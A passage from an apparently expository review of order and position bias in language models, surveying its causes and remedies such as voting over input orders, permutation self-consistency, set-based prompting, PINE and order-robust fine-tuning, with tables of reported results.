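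The pattern disappeared when Yi and colleagues removed the punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]", which merged the documents into one block of text. The causal mask and the residual connections work the same way with or without punctuation, so they can't explain this result on their own. Chowdhury found something similar after joining 300-token excerpts from different documents. Influence rose sharply where one excerpt met the next in the trained model, but not in the untrained one. Models evidently learn to respond to the boundaries between documents, so a prompt's formatting may affect which documents have an advantage.

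### What training adds

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) argue in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs* that the U-shape is an adaptation to what training requires. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. In one task, the model had to repeat the whole list in any order. In another, it had to repeat only the last one to seven words.

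Models trained on the whole-list task recalled nearly everything but tended to start with the first words. Those trained on the other task did better the closer a word was to the end. When the researchers trained GPT-2 on both tasks together, its recall of the whole list became U-shaped. The Llama model still recalled almost every word, but it started from either the beginning or the end.

Recency in these experiments follows directly from the training task, but primacy doesn't, because the whole-list task gave every position equal importance. To find what causes primacy, Salvatore and colleagues trained two other designs on that task. A recurrent network, which reads one item at a time, also tended to start at the beginning. T5, which reads its input without a causal mask, started from every position about equally often. This supports the idea that reading in one direction causes primacy,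 though T5 differs from GPT-2 in other ways.

Wu and colleagues also varied the training data, using small networks that received eight labelled items and had to give the label of the one that matched a final query. When the matching item was equally likely to be in any position during training, the networks favoured earlier items, and more layers strengthened the preference. The networks favoured both ends of the list (a U-shape) only when the match was always first or last in training, and only if they had position encodings. Networks with a causal mask but no position encodings learned the bias towards the first item but not the last.

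MIT's popular account, *Unpacking the bias of large language models* (2025), reports the U-shaped result and names training data as one cause of position bias, but it doesn't mention that the training data behind that result favoured both ends.

News articles usually put the main facts first, and in MS MARCO, a collection widely used to train search systems, the relevant passage is often near the start of a document. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, tested how changing this pattern in the training data affects dense retrievers, which turn each text into a list of numbers and find the documents whose numbers are closest to those of a question. They trained each of eight small models with different designs on about 41,000 questions whose answers lay in the first third of a Wikipedia article. They then repeated the training with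 answers in the middle third, in the last third, and spread evenly over all three.

All eight models retrieved evidence best when it was in the part of the document where the answers had been during training. Sensitivity to position is 1 minus the ratio of the worst score to the best. For BERT-base, which has no causal mask, it was 0.28 after training with answers at the beginning of documents, 0.53 after training with answers at the end, and 0.14 after balanced training. Across the benchmarks, balanced training reduced sensitivity by 56% to 87%.

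Before this training, models without a causal mask slightly favoured the beginning and models with one favoured the end, which is also a problem for any explanation based on the mask alone. The masked models took their summary of a document from its last token, so residual connections may explain why they favoured the end.

Further training can also reduce a larger language model's weakness in the middle of its input. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) describes how Hunyuan-A13B changed as its developers continued training it on long texts. With inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model initially gave low probability to the correct answer when the relevant fact was between 30% and 80% of the way through. More training substantially reduced this problem. Chowdhury's finding that the middle stays weak may therefore not apply to models trained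 extensively on long inputs, or to measures of retrieval.

### Which causes have been tested by intervention

The best evidence for a cause of order effects comes from changing only that factor, and training data has the strongest evidence of this kind. Yu and colleagues changed only the position of the answers in the training data, and the direction of the bias changed with it in eight different designs. However, their models had at most 1.1 billion parameters and searched for documents instead of writing text, so the size of the effect may not carry over to chatbots.

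Researchers have also intervened on the model itself:

| Cause | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Causal mask and depth | Wu and colleagues added or removed the mask, and varied the number of layers, in small networks | The mask created a bias towards the first item, and depth increased the preference for early items |
| Residual connections | Herasimchyk and colleagues made attention contribute more or less, relative to the residual connection, in six trained models | The influence of early and late tokens moved in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons |
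| Attention sinks | Salvatore and colleagues disrupted whole attention layers that contained a strong sink | Primacy disappeared and recall of the whole list got worse, but recall of the last few words barely changed |

The test of residual connections measured influence, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and accuracy for future work. The test of sinks disrupted a whole layer, which also removes whatever else that layer does, so it cannot isolate the effect of the sinks.

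For position encodings, *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) reports a more targeted change, which reduces the effect of position on the attention heads that draw on solved examples in the prompt. (A head is one of several parallel attention calculations in a layer.) The researchers tested Llama and GPT-J, two older models, on five datasets with the examples in different orders. The variation in accuracy fell for all ten combinations of model and dataset, though for one it fell only from 0.41 to 0.40.

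The link between attention to documents and correct answers is still only a correlation. Yi and colleagues gave models two relevant documents and one irrelevant one in all six orders, and accuracy was higher in the orders where the relevant documents received the most attention. But reordering the documents changed both their positions and the attention they received, so the test can't separate the effects of the two. They also argue mathematically that more attention to the correct document raises the probability of the correct answer, but the argument depends on simplifying assumptions about how the model represents documents.

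Comparisons between existing models are even weaker evidence, because the models differ in many ways at once. *PosIR* (2026), a comparison of ten retrieval models, suggests that design choices alone may not be the main source of position bias, or that training data hides their effect. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) found that the importance of each position stayed similar across different texts, even after the researchers scrambled the words. This suggests that the bias comes from the model rather than the particular text, but it can't separate the effects of the model's design from those of its training.

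None of these experiments changed a single cause in a leading current model and measured the effect on its answers or summaries.

### Why the causes don't predict the direction

The causal mask increases the influence of early text, while residual connections and distance-based encodings increase the influence of recent text. Training can add to either effect. Whether a model favours early or late documents depends on the balance between these effects, which can differ even between models with nearly the same design.

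Yi and colleagues gave ten models five documents per question, once with the most relevant document first and once in the reverse order, with that document last, just before the question. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the most relevant document came last instead of first, for two sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents.

| Model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
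|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B-Instruct | −2.0 | −2.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | +2.4 | +2.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | −0.2 | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +1.0 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.3 | +1.9 |

All five models have a causal mask, residual connections and rotary encodings, yet InternLM3 did better with the most relevant document first and Llama-3-8B did better with it last. The two Llama models differ only in their training. Differences of a point or less may be noise, since Yi and colleagues report no same-order control, but InternLM3 and Llama-3-8B differ in the same direction on both datasets.

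Nor can one predict the size of the effect from the design. In the English document test by Li and colleagues, Qwen3-235B had a much smaller position gap than Qwen3-1.7B, although the two use the same basic components. Under Wu and colleagues' theory, additional layers favour early text, so a larger model with more layers might be more biased, but better training or greater capacity apparently more than compensates.

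A researcher with access to a model's parameters can use the method of Herasimchyk and colleagues to estimate how much influence each position has. That estimate isn't enough to predict which documents the model will use to answer a question, because that also depends on the documents' content, the formatting and the length of the input. Outsiders don't have the parameters of commercial models such as GPT-5.2, so they have to reorder the documents and measure how the output changes.

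Even a perfect balance between early and late positions wouldn't make a model order-invariant, because the causal mask would still make each document's representation depend on which documents came before it.

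## Remedies that change the procedure

Most users can't retrain a model or alter its attention, but they can change the order of the documents, the number of requests, the wording of the prompt and how the work is divided.

The easiest remedy is to fix the order of the documents before sending the prompt. A program that always sorts them by the same rule, such as alphabetically by their text, produces the same prompt whatever order they arrive in. The order of arrival then can't affect the output, though identical requests may still produce different outputs. But position bias remains and favours the same documents every time, so people could learn to start their comments with the letter A. A random order removes that incentive, although each summary still favours whichever comments come first. Reducing the bias within one answer takes several requests, each with a different order.

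### Voting and abstaining

One remedy is to ask the same question with the inputs in several orders and take the most common answer. Paruchuri and colleagues compared this majority vote with a more cautious procedure, which asks in two orders and gives an answer only if both produce the same one. They used answers from the two Gemini models, across 26 combinations of model, dataset and type of reordering.

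| Procedure | Requests per question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One order | 1 | 0.629 |
| Two orders, answer only if they agree | 2 | 0.648 on the 79.7% of questions answered |
| Majority of three orders | 3 | 0.648 |
| Majority of six orders | 6 | 0.640 |

Voting over three orders raised accuracy by about two points but took three times the computation, and voting over six did no better. The gain is small because voting can also make a model less accurate. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and a model picks the right one in 60% of orders. A vote over three random orders raises its chance of being right to 65%. If it picks the right one in only 40% of orders, the vote lowers its chance to 35%. If the model gives the same wrong answer in every order, voting changes nothing. Even using the correct answers to choose the best of the six orders would have raised accuracy only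 to 0.674.

Abstaining withholds answers without correcting any, and some of those withheld are right, so accuracy over all questions must fall if an abstention counts as wrong. Paruchuri and colleagues put that accuracy at about 0.59. Multiplying 0.648 by 0.797 gives only 0.52, perhaps because both figures are averages over tests with different shares of answered questions. The procedure makes sense when someone can look into the withheld questions, or when a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. It also misses some unstable answers. On text questions, comparing two orders found between 47% and 80% of the flips found with six.

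Part of the benefit of voting may come from repetition alone. In the same study, when answer options were reordered, voting over different orders scored 5 to 11 points lower than voting over repeats of one order with some randomness. For text passages, six different orders matched six repeats or beat them by up to 9 points. Tests of voting over several orders should therefore include a comparison with voting over the same number of identical requests.

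Small models have more to gain. Khan and colleagues averaged the answer probabilities over four rotations of the options, which raised accuracy by 5.3 points for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 3.8 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter one. Averaging over just two orders raised it by 3.5 and 3.2 points. Averaging was about as accurate as voting, and it also takes into account how much probability the model gave each answer in each order. In a single order, the smaller model gave its chosen answer an average probability of 68% but was right only 49% of the time. After averaging, the probability fell to 58% and accuracy rose to 55%. The method needs access to the probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

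Low agreement between orders is also a useful sign that an answer may be wrong. When a question the smaller model got right was compared with one it got wrong, the four orders agreed more on the first about 70% of the time, against the 50% expected if agreement were unrelated to correctness. For the larger model, the figure was 80%.

### Choosing the orders

Five documents have 120 possible orders, but five of them are enough for each document to occupy each place once:

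ABCDE, BCDEA, CDEAB, DEABC, EABCD

In a set of rotations, each order moves the first document of the previous order to the end. Averaging over the set cancels any fixed advantage of a position. In the street example, ten rotations put every comment among the first three exactly three times, so the double weight for early comments benefits all comments equally. For 1,000 comments, ten rotations in steps of 100 would put each comment once in each tenth of the list.

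Rotation does not balance the positions of documents relative to each other. In the five orders above, A comes directly before B four times, E comes before A four times, and A is never next to C or D. If a model interprets B in light of A, rotation barely changes that. The 120 possible orders form 24 such sets of five, and the average result can differ from one set to another.

Khan and colleagues found that averaging over rotations removed about half of the disagreement between orders. They averaged over the four rotations of the original order and, separately, over the four rotations of the reversed order, then compared the two results. The smaller model's answers differed on 19% of questions, down from 42% with single orders. For the larger model, the figure fell from 28% to 15%.

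Using both sets together makes every document precede every other equally often, but takes twice as many runs. With five documents, A is still never next to C or D. Ten carefully chosen orders can balance the neighbours too, so that each document directly follows every other one twice. Random shuffles balance all these relations on average, but not exactly in a small sample.

### Combining rankings

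A plain vote fails when the output is a ranking, because each input order may produce a different ranking. Suppose a model ranks hotel reviews X, Y and Z by usefulness and returns YZX, ZYX and YXZ for three input orders. No ranking has a majority, but two of the three put Y before Z, two put Z before X, and all three put Y before X. The ranking YZX agrees with all these majorities.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, call this method permutation self-consistency. They shuffle the list, have the model rank it, repeat this up to 20 times and choose the central ranking, which minimises

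total distance = sum over all output rankings of the number of pairs placed in the opposite order

In the example, YZX disagrees with the other two rankings on one pair each, so its total distance is 2. Any other ranking has a larger total.

With 20 shuffles, GPT-3.5's score for sorting ten arithmetic expressions by value rose from 64.0 to 75.2, and GPT-4's from 83.5 to 89.6, where 100 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. In a search task where GPT-4 ranked 20 passages by relevance to a question, its score rose from 73.2 to 76.9 on one set of questions and from 72.0 to 78.5 on another. Five shuffles gave about 67% of the improvement from 20, so each later one adds little. Because the requests can run at the same time, the method increases the cost more than the waiting time.

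Tang and colleagues prove that the central ranking approaches the true one as the number of shuffles grows, if each output gets some of the list right and orders the rest at random. Shuffling helps to meet that condition by scattering errors caused by position, but it doesn't scatter errors caused by content. A model that overrates a passage because it is long will do so wherever the passage appears in the list, so the central ranking will overrate it too. RankVicuna, a model trained on shuffled lists, gained almost nothing from the method on average, probably because it had less position bias to remove.

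### Comparing the claims in several summaries

Majority voting can't be applied to whole summaries, because ten summaries of the same reviews will have ten different wordings. Voting on each claim separately is possible, but it removes rare views. In the earlier example, 20 people hold rare views and each summary includes a random five of them, so a given view has a 10% chance of appearing in at least three out of five summaries. The vote would drop about 18 of the 20 views, and the result would look stable because those views were missing.

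A better procedure uses the summaries to find out which claims depend on order, and then goes back to the documents to decide what to do with them. For ten hotel reviews, it could work like this:

1. Generate ten summaries, one for each rotation of the reviews.
2. Generate ten more from one unchanged order, as a same-order control.
3. Split all the summaries into short claims and match those that mean the same.
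4. Check each claim against each review separately, and count the reviews that support it.
5. Keep the claims that are stable and supported, delete the unsupported ones, and flag those that depend on order.

The results might look like this invented example:

| Claim | Summaries from ten orders | Summaries from ten repeats | Supporting reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| The location is convenient | 10 | 10 | 8 |
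| The rooms are noisy at night | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| The breakfast is good | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| The pool was closed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The staff are rude | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The claim about the location stays in the summary. Whether the noise is mentioned depends on the order, since it appeared in every repeat but in only four of the ten orders. Three guests complained about it, so it belongs in the summary, along with that number. Mentions of the breakfast vary just as much without reordering, which suggests that the model is choosing among points of similar importance and has no room for all of them. Whether to include the pool depends on what the reader needs. The claim about the staff should be removed because no review supports it. If some summaries had said that most guests were satisfied and others that most were not, counting the guests would settle the question, whereas a vote among the summaries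 would only count the model's own errors.

The separate checks in step 4 matter because a checker that receives all the documents at once can have its own position bias. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o judge whether summaries were faithful, meaning that the sources supported their claims. Reordering the sources changed GPT-4o's accuracy by up to 7.8 points. Checking one document at a time and taking the best match avoids this bias and was nearly as accurate, at 63.3% compared with 64.1%. But guessing would score 50% on this measure, so both methods make many mistakes. A person should read at least the flagged claims and the reviews behind them.

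Order can bias the result again in the last step, when the model writes the final text. If ten summaries are pasted into a prompt, the model may favour the first summary just as it favoured the first review. Wan and colleagues tried something similar by having GPT-4o summarise documents in different orders and then combine the results. They write that they used all possible orders, but ten documents would require 3.6 million summaries, so they presumably used fewer in that case. The combined summaries were less faithful than those from a single plain prompt on all five datasets. It is safer to give the model the list of approved claims, sorted by the number of supporting reviews, and then check that each claim appears in the final text. The claims with the most support then come first, so a model that gives more weight to the top of the list does less harm.

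The procedure requires 20 summaries, then ten short checks for each distinct claim. That is too much work for someone choosing a hotel, but reasonable for a council deciding whether to close a street. There seems to be no published test of the whole procedure, so the case for it rests on the evidence for its parts.

### Prompts and longer reasoning

Changing the prompt requires far fewer resources, but it works poorly. When Paruchuri and colleagues told five models that the order didn't matter, the average flip rate rose by 2 points. Wan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to pay special attention to the documents at the top, in the middle or at the bottom. Instructions of this kind evidently have some effect, but the user can't predict what it will be. Asking for the middle made the summaries more faithful to the middle documents on two of five datasets. On another, asking for the top improved faithfulness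 to the middle documents more than asking for the middle did.

A more elaborate prompt has the model restate the evidence in a standard form before it answers. Paruchuri and colleagues tested this on the two Gemini models, using 50 or 100 questions per test and six orders for each question.

| Test | Model | Flip rate, plain prompt | Flip rate, evidence restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical text passages | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
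| Medical text passages | Gemini-Flash 3 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Harder general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Common sense | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Visual mathematics | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Visual mathematics | Gemini-Flash 3 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Only one of the six results is a clear improvement, and even that may be partly due to chance. In the earlier comparison with a same-order control, the same model's flip rate on medical passages was only 0.20 without any remedy, so its baseline varied between tests by almost as much as the remedy lowered it. The method is also inherently limited, because the model still reads the evidence in a particular order when it writes the restatement.

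Combining remedies raised the flip rate on the medical passages. When the researchers added a step that reconciled several passes over the evidence, Gemini-Pro's rate went back up from 0.18 to 0.29, and Gemini-Flash's rose from 0.30 to 0.40.

More reasoning makes answers more stable on hard questions but helps little on easy ones. When Paruchuri and colleagues raised the limit on Gemini-Pro's thinking from about 1,000 to 24,000 tokens, its flip rate on medical passages fell from 0.41 to 0.28. On MMLU-Pro, which was easy for the models, the rate stayed at 0.10 or 0.11 whatever the limit.

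### Position bias in long summaries

Another approach is to divide the collection so that no request contains a long list. The two main studies of this approach first measured the bias it is meant to remove.

Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, tested six models on ten datasets. They searched the source text for each pair of neighbouring words in a summary. Human summaries drew more on the beginning of most sources, and the models' summaries did so more strongly.

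That could reflect a sensible choice of content, so the researchers also ran a controlled test. They put one relevant document among several unrelated ones, labelled each as relevant or irrelevant, and told the model to summarise only the relevant one. Scores dropped noticeably when that document was in the middle. Flan-UL2 did best when it came last, XGen-7B and Mistral-7B when it came first, and GPT-3.5 and two Llama-2 models when it came either first or last. GPT-3.5's summaries were coherent wherever the document was placed, but they were less informative and less faithful when it was in the middle.

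A second test is less convincing because two related news articles usually contain nearly everything a summary needs. Ravaut and colleagues kept the first and last of five news articles and replaced the middle three with unrelated ones. GPT-3.5 retained about 90% of its score, and the researchers concluded that models largely ignore the middle. But it retained 93% when given only the first and last articles.

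Wan and colleagues measured faithfulness instead. They matched each sentence of a summary to the document that best supported it, then compared the average support across document positions. On four of their six datasets, most models were less faithful to the middle documents than to the first and last. Low faithfulness differs from low coverage because a summary can describe a document at length and still get it wrong.

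They also moved the most important documents to the beginning, middle or end of GPT-4o's input. The summaries scored 67.6, 62.1 and 68.2 for faithfulness on sets of scientific abstracts, and 62.7, 66.5 and 84.6 on sets of 100 documents. Wan and colleagues write that models are generally most faithful when the important documents come first or stay in their original order, but GPT-4o was more faithful with them at the end than at the beginning on all three of their collections of separate documents. For ordinary news the difference was 0.6 points, which may be noise.

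### When splitting the work helps

Ravaut and colleagues built a test called MiddleSum from 225 long texts whose important content starts at least 1,200 words in. For hierarchical summarisation, they split each text into blocks of up to 1,500 words. In the incremental method, the model read one block at a time and updated a running summary. The table gives scores for ROUGE-2, the version of ROUGE that counts two-word sequences.

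| Model | Context window (tokens) | One prompt | Hierarchical | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4,000 | 10.96 | 11.33 | 12.56 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4,000 | 11.07 | 10.24 | 11.90 |
| XGen-7B | 8,000 | 8.92 | 9.87 | 9.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 8,000 | 7.16 | 10.78 | 10.15 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16,000 | 12.33 | 8.59 | 12.04 |

The texts average about 11,000 tokens. In a single prompt, the Llama-2 models received only about the first third of a typical text, while splitting the text let them process all of it. Mistral-7B, which gained the most, could accept longer inputs, but its summaries got worse as inputs approached 8,000 tokens. GPT-3.5 could process most of the texts whole, and the hierarchical method lowered its score by almost a third. Much of the gain for the open models therefore seems to come from avoiding inputs they couldn't handle rather than from treating positions more evenly.

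The results of Wan and colleagues fit this explanation. They tested the remedies on GPT-4o with inputs averaging between 800 and 7,600 words, which fit easily in its window without splitting. Both methods produced less faithful summaries than the plain prompt on all five datasets. Every extra stage gives the model another chance to drop or distort a detail, and the final stage can't recover what an earlier one left out. The incremental method also introduced a position bias. On three datasets, some documents had no sentence in the summary, because the model tended either to keep what it had written about the first document or to replace it with text about the last.

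The effect also depends on the type of text. On scientific papers, the hierarchical method raised the ROUGE-2 scores of all four open models by 1.1 to 4.2 points, perhaps because each section of such a paper makes sense on its own. On news, it lowered the scores of the two Llama-2 models and GPT-3.5 by 3.4 to 4.2 points. Ravaut and colleagues write that both methods seem to harm performance on non-scientific text, but on government reports the incremental method raised ROUGE-2 for all five models.

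The remaining disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Neither ROUGE nor an average faithfulness score measures whether a summary treats its sources equally. With the hierarchical method, Llama-2-13B relied noticeably less on the beginning of the text, although its ROUGE-2 score fell. Two-level summaries of parliamentary debates also represented speakers more evenly, partly by reducing the coverage of those who spoke first. Splitting can therefore make a summary fairer but lower its score, so whether to use it depends on the summary's purpose.

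How the collection is split also affects the balance of views in the summary. Suppose the ten comments on the street go into two blocks of five, each with three supporters and two opponents. The model may write in both block summaries that most residents support the plan, and then leave the opponents out of the final summary. If the model instead labels each comment separately as for or against and a program counts the labels, the result is six to four whatever the order of the comments, as long as the labels are correct. The model can then write the summary around that count.

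## Remedies that change the model

Voting over ten orders takes ten requests and usually leaves some order sensitivity. People who run a model on their own computers can instead change how it handles position, so that a single request gives the same result whatever the order of the inputs, or train it to depend less on order.

### Three documents at the same positions

*Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called set-based prompting. It changes only the position numbers and the attention mask, not the model's parameters.

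An ordinary model numbers all the tokens in a prompt consecutively, so a document's positions depend on what comes before it. Set-based prompting starts every document at the same position number.

| Part of the prompt | Ordinary, order A, B, C | Ordinary, order C, B, A | Set-based, any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1–10 | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Document A | 11–110 | 211–310 | 11–110 |
| Document B | 111–190 | 131–210 | 11–90 |
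| Document C | 191–310 | 11–130 | 11–130 |
| Start of the question | 311 | 311 | 131 |

The new mask lets the tokens of a document attend to the instructions and to earlier tokens of the same document, but not to other documents. The question and everything the model writes after it can attend to the instructions and all the documents.

Each document's representation then depends only on the instructions and its own text, at positions that never change. When the model processes the question, it takes a weighted average over the tokens of all three documents, and the order of the terms doesn't affect the average. This holds in every layer, so all six orders give the same output. McIlroy-Young and colleagues prove this for any number of items.

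The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Cheng and colleagues applied the same structure to answer options in LLaVA-1.5-7B and tested 75 questions in all 24 orders. With 16-bit numbers, the model gave the same answer in every order on 93% of questions, compared with 49% without the change. This rose to 100% with 32-bit numbers, and also when the software always did its additions in the same order.

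Numbering the documents also breaks the guarantee that order doesn't matter, because labels such as "Document 1" put the order back into the input. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues numbered the answer options, accuracy rose but order could matter again. A label that stays with its document when the order changes, such as a guest's name or a date, doesn't break the guarantee.

### The cost of isolating documents

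In an ordinary prompt, the model can draw on documents A and B when it processes document C. Set-based prompting prevents this. Suppose one of the ten residents writes that the shopkeepers are wrong about deliveries. The model has to process this comment without access to what the shopkeepers wrote. It can still connect the comments when it writes the summary, but it has fewer steps to do so. A summary of a collection relies on such connections, for example to report that two medical trials contradict each other.

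McIlroy-Young and colleagues measured how the remedy affected accuracy mainly on multiple-choice questions, using eight models with up to 13 billion parameters. On 9,741 common-sense questions, all but one of the models scored within the range set by the normal and reversed orders. This is a lenient test, because the range runs from the number of questions a model gets right in both orders to the number it gets right in at least one. For the invented model that answered 80 of 100 questions correctly in each order and 70 in both, the range is 70 to 90, so its score could drop from 80 to 71 and still fall within it.

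A stricter comparison used all 24 orders of MMLU options. With set-based prompting, the Llama 2 models scored at least as well as in a middling order, but Llama 3 did about as badly as in its worst order. With ten documents from the *Lost in the Middle* test, separating the documents into groups worked better than isolating each one. But if the documents within a group stay in sequence, their order can still affect the answer.

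Isolation does more harm when the task is to compare things. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, tested parallel context windows, an earlier method with the same design, on models choosing the better of two responses. Accuracy fell from 64.8% to 61.7% for Llama-3-8B and from 60.9% to 55.2% for Qwen1.5-7B. In a more extreme case, Cheng and colleagues blocked attention between an image and the question about it. Average accuracy fell in all six comparisons, by 6.5 to 23.5 points. Letting the image and the question attend to each other recovered about two-thirds of the average loss.

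### Ordering documents by the model's own attention

Wang and colleagues' own method, PINE, lets every document attend to all the others, while the words inside each document keep their order. The documents still need positions relative to one another, and PINE derives these from the model's attention:

importance of B to A = total attention from A's tokens to B's tokens ÷ number of tokens in B

PINE calculates how important the documents are to one another without using position encodings, so the input order can't influence the result. When the model updates document A, it treats A as the last document and places the most important other document closest to it. If B is more important to A than C is, the order is C, B, A. When the model updates B, it might use A, C, B. The question gets its own ranking of all three. The model repeats this in every layer and attention head, and Wang and colleagues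 prove that the output is then the same for every input order. Like set-based prompting, PINE needs no training.

Dividing by the length of B was important. In early trials without that step, the models favoured long documents instead of early ones.

With Llama-3-70B and questions from the *Lost in the Middle* test, PINE scored 1.2 points above the ordinary model's average with 10 documents but 2.0 points below it with 20. Wang and colleagues suspect that the importance scores become less reliable as documents are added. Their code for PINE, which they had not optimised, took about eight times as long as ordinary processing with 20 documents and twice as long with two responses.

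Wang and colleagues put most emphasis on judging answers to reasoning problems, where they report that PINE gains 8 to 10 points in most cases. Part of that gain seems to come from an unusually low baseline, the score with shuffled responses. Llama-3-70B was right 87.8% of the time when the better response always came first, 80.3% when it always came second and 78.9% when the researchers shuffled the responses. A shuffle mixes the two orders, so its score should be close to their average of about 84%. PINE scored 87.6%, 8.7 points above the shuffled score but only about 3.5 above the average. Across all nine models, PINE's mean gain is 7.1 points over the shuffled score and about 3.5 over the average of the two orders.

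Chu and colleagues later tried PINE on Llama-3.2-3B and found accuracy 5 to 7 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. But the answers still changed with the order of the inputs. On one set of document questions, the most common answer appeared in only 82% of orders on average. Under the theorem, only rounding should make the answers change, so their version of PINE probably didn't meet the theorem's conditions, and the accuracy figures are weak evidence about the method.

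### Training a model for unordered input

Set-based prompting and PINE both give a finished model a kind of input that it never received in training. Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, adapt a pretrained model to prompts that mix ordinary text with sets. In a question about cities, for example, the question is text, while Budapest, Paris and the other options form a set. They make four changes:

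1. Set every token's position to zero.
2. Replace the causal mask with a prefix mask, under which the tokens of the prompt can attend to later ones too.
3. Add set positions, which mark the order of tokens within an item but not the order of the items.
4. Add an attention mask designed for sets.

The first two changes make the output independent of the order of the items, but on their own they would also remove the order of the words, and the model would lose the information about who blamed whom. The other two restore the structure inside each item without ranking the items. As Chu and colleagues point out, a new design like this needs further training, which usually costs more than ordinary fine-tuning.

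Training can also restore accuracy that models lose under set-based prompting. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, fine-tuned models on prompts in the set-based format. This significantly improved accuracy on MMLU, and on two other multiple-choice tests that weren't part of the training.

*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) provides a more detailed comparison. A decision model, such as Jev, receives a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. Companies use such models to route documents or to choose an AI agent's next action. All ten existing models that Liu and colleagues tested were sensitive to order. When a question counted as right only if every tested order gave the right answer, OpenAI's Decisions API lost 2.2% of its average accuracy with four options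 and 55.8% with 151. Some of the increase comes from the test, which used as many orders as options, so each question had 151 chances to fail instead of four.

They then compared eight remedies on one model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they fine-tuned on 891,107 examples. Tree attention is essentially set-based prompting, with the options as parallel branches after a shared question. The table gives averages over seven datasets of knowledge questions, customer requests and web tasks.

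| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Right in every tested order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 67.9 | 57.5 |
| Training four times on the data, in new orders | 67.7 | 58.2 |
| Averaging over eight random orders | 68.7 | 65.1 |
| Encoding each option without the question | 60.5 | 60.5 |
| Tree attention added after training | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| Tree attention during training | 67.9 | 67.9 |

Tree attention lowered scores by 1.1 points when the researchers added it to the finished model, but caused no average loss when they trained the model with it. Each training step took about 20% longer, but the model still needed only one pass to answer a question. Correcting the model's general preference for certain positions didn't help, which suggests that most of its instability was specific to individual questions.

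Separate encoding did much worse because the model processed the options without access to the question. On questions with a negation, such as which option is *not* true, it scored 44.4%, compared with 68.0% for the model without a remedy. This suggests putting the question or summary instructions before the documents when using set-based prompting, so that the model can take the task into account as it processes each document.

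### Learning from the original model

Cheng and colleagues recovered lost accuracy through distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The original model answered about 1,600 multiple-choice questions about images, each in its original order. A copy with shared positions then learned to match the original's probabilities. Training changed only a small set of parameters added to the attention layers. The copies prevented items from attending to one another, except when an image and its question were swapped, in which case each could attend to the other.

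The researchers tested three models in eight settings that reordered answer options, images, solved examples, or the image and the question. Each cell gives average accuracy, then the percentage of questions the model got right in every order.

| Model | Original | Shared positions, no training | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.1 / 44.3 | 53.5 / 53.0 | 56.4 / 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 66.4 / 56.6 | 69.5 / 68.3 | 72.4 / 71.6 |
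| InternVL3.5-4B | 66.3 / 58.9 | 67.1 / 66.2 | 69.7 / 69.2 |

After distillation, the share of questions that a model answered the same way in every order rose from 73.2% to 98.2%, averaged over the three models. For Qwen and InternVL, the distilled model was also 4 to 5 points more accurate than a majority vote over all the orders. For LLaVA, the vote was slightly more accurate.

InternVL's gain in average accuracy comes entirely from one test of 153 questions comparing two books, where its accuracy rose from 52.9% to 80.4%. Without that test, its average accuracy stays at 68.2%, but the share of questions it answers correctly in every order still rises by about 7 points. Stability therefore improved more broadly than accuracy.

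### Rewarding correct answers in every order

A simpler kind of training keeps the ordinary model design and shows the model each example in several orders. Chu and colleagues made eight shuffled copies of each of 2,000 training examples and compared fine-tuning on these copies with fine-tuning on the originals. They also tested their own method, DGAO, which uses reinforcement learning. The model answers each question with the inputs in eight different orders, and training makes the rewarded answers more probable.

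Consistency is the share of the eight orders that gave the most common answer, and overconfidence is the largest share that gave the same wrong answer, both averaged over questions. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B, in percent. The first two datasets have five documents per question, and the other two are mathematics problems with four solved examples.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Consistency | Overconfidence |
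|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 | Original order | 73.7 | 89.0 | 18.5 |
| | Shuffled copies | 58.1 | 82.6 | 29.2 |
| | DGAO | 75.4 | 89.6 | 17.6 |
| SearchQA | Original order | 58.7 | 81.2 | 25.9 |
| | Shuffled copies | 56.3 | 86.5 | 33.5 |
| | DGAO | 62.5 | 84.7 | 25.4 |
| GSM8K | Original order | 22.9 | 56.8 | 37.6 |
| | Shuffled copies | 14.4 | 58.0 | 46.9 |
| | DGAO | 23.2 | 58.5 | 34.7 |
| CM17K | Original order | 15.1 | 70.5 | 56.8 |
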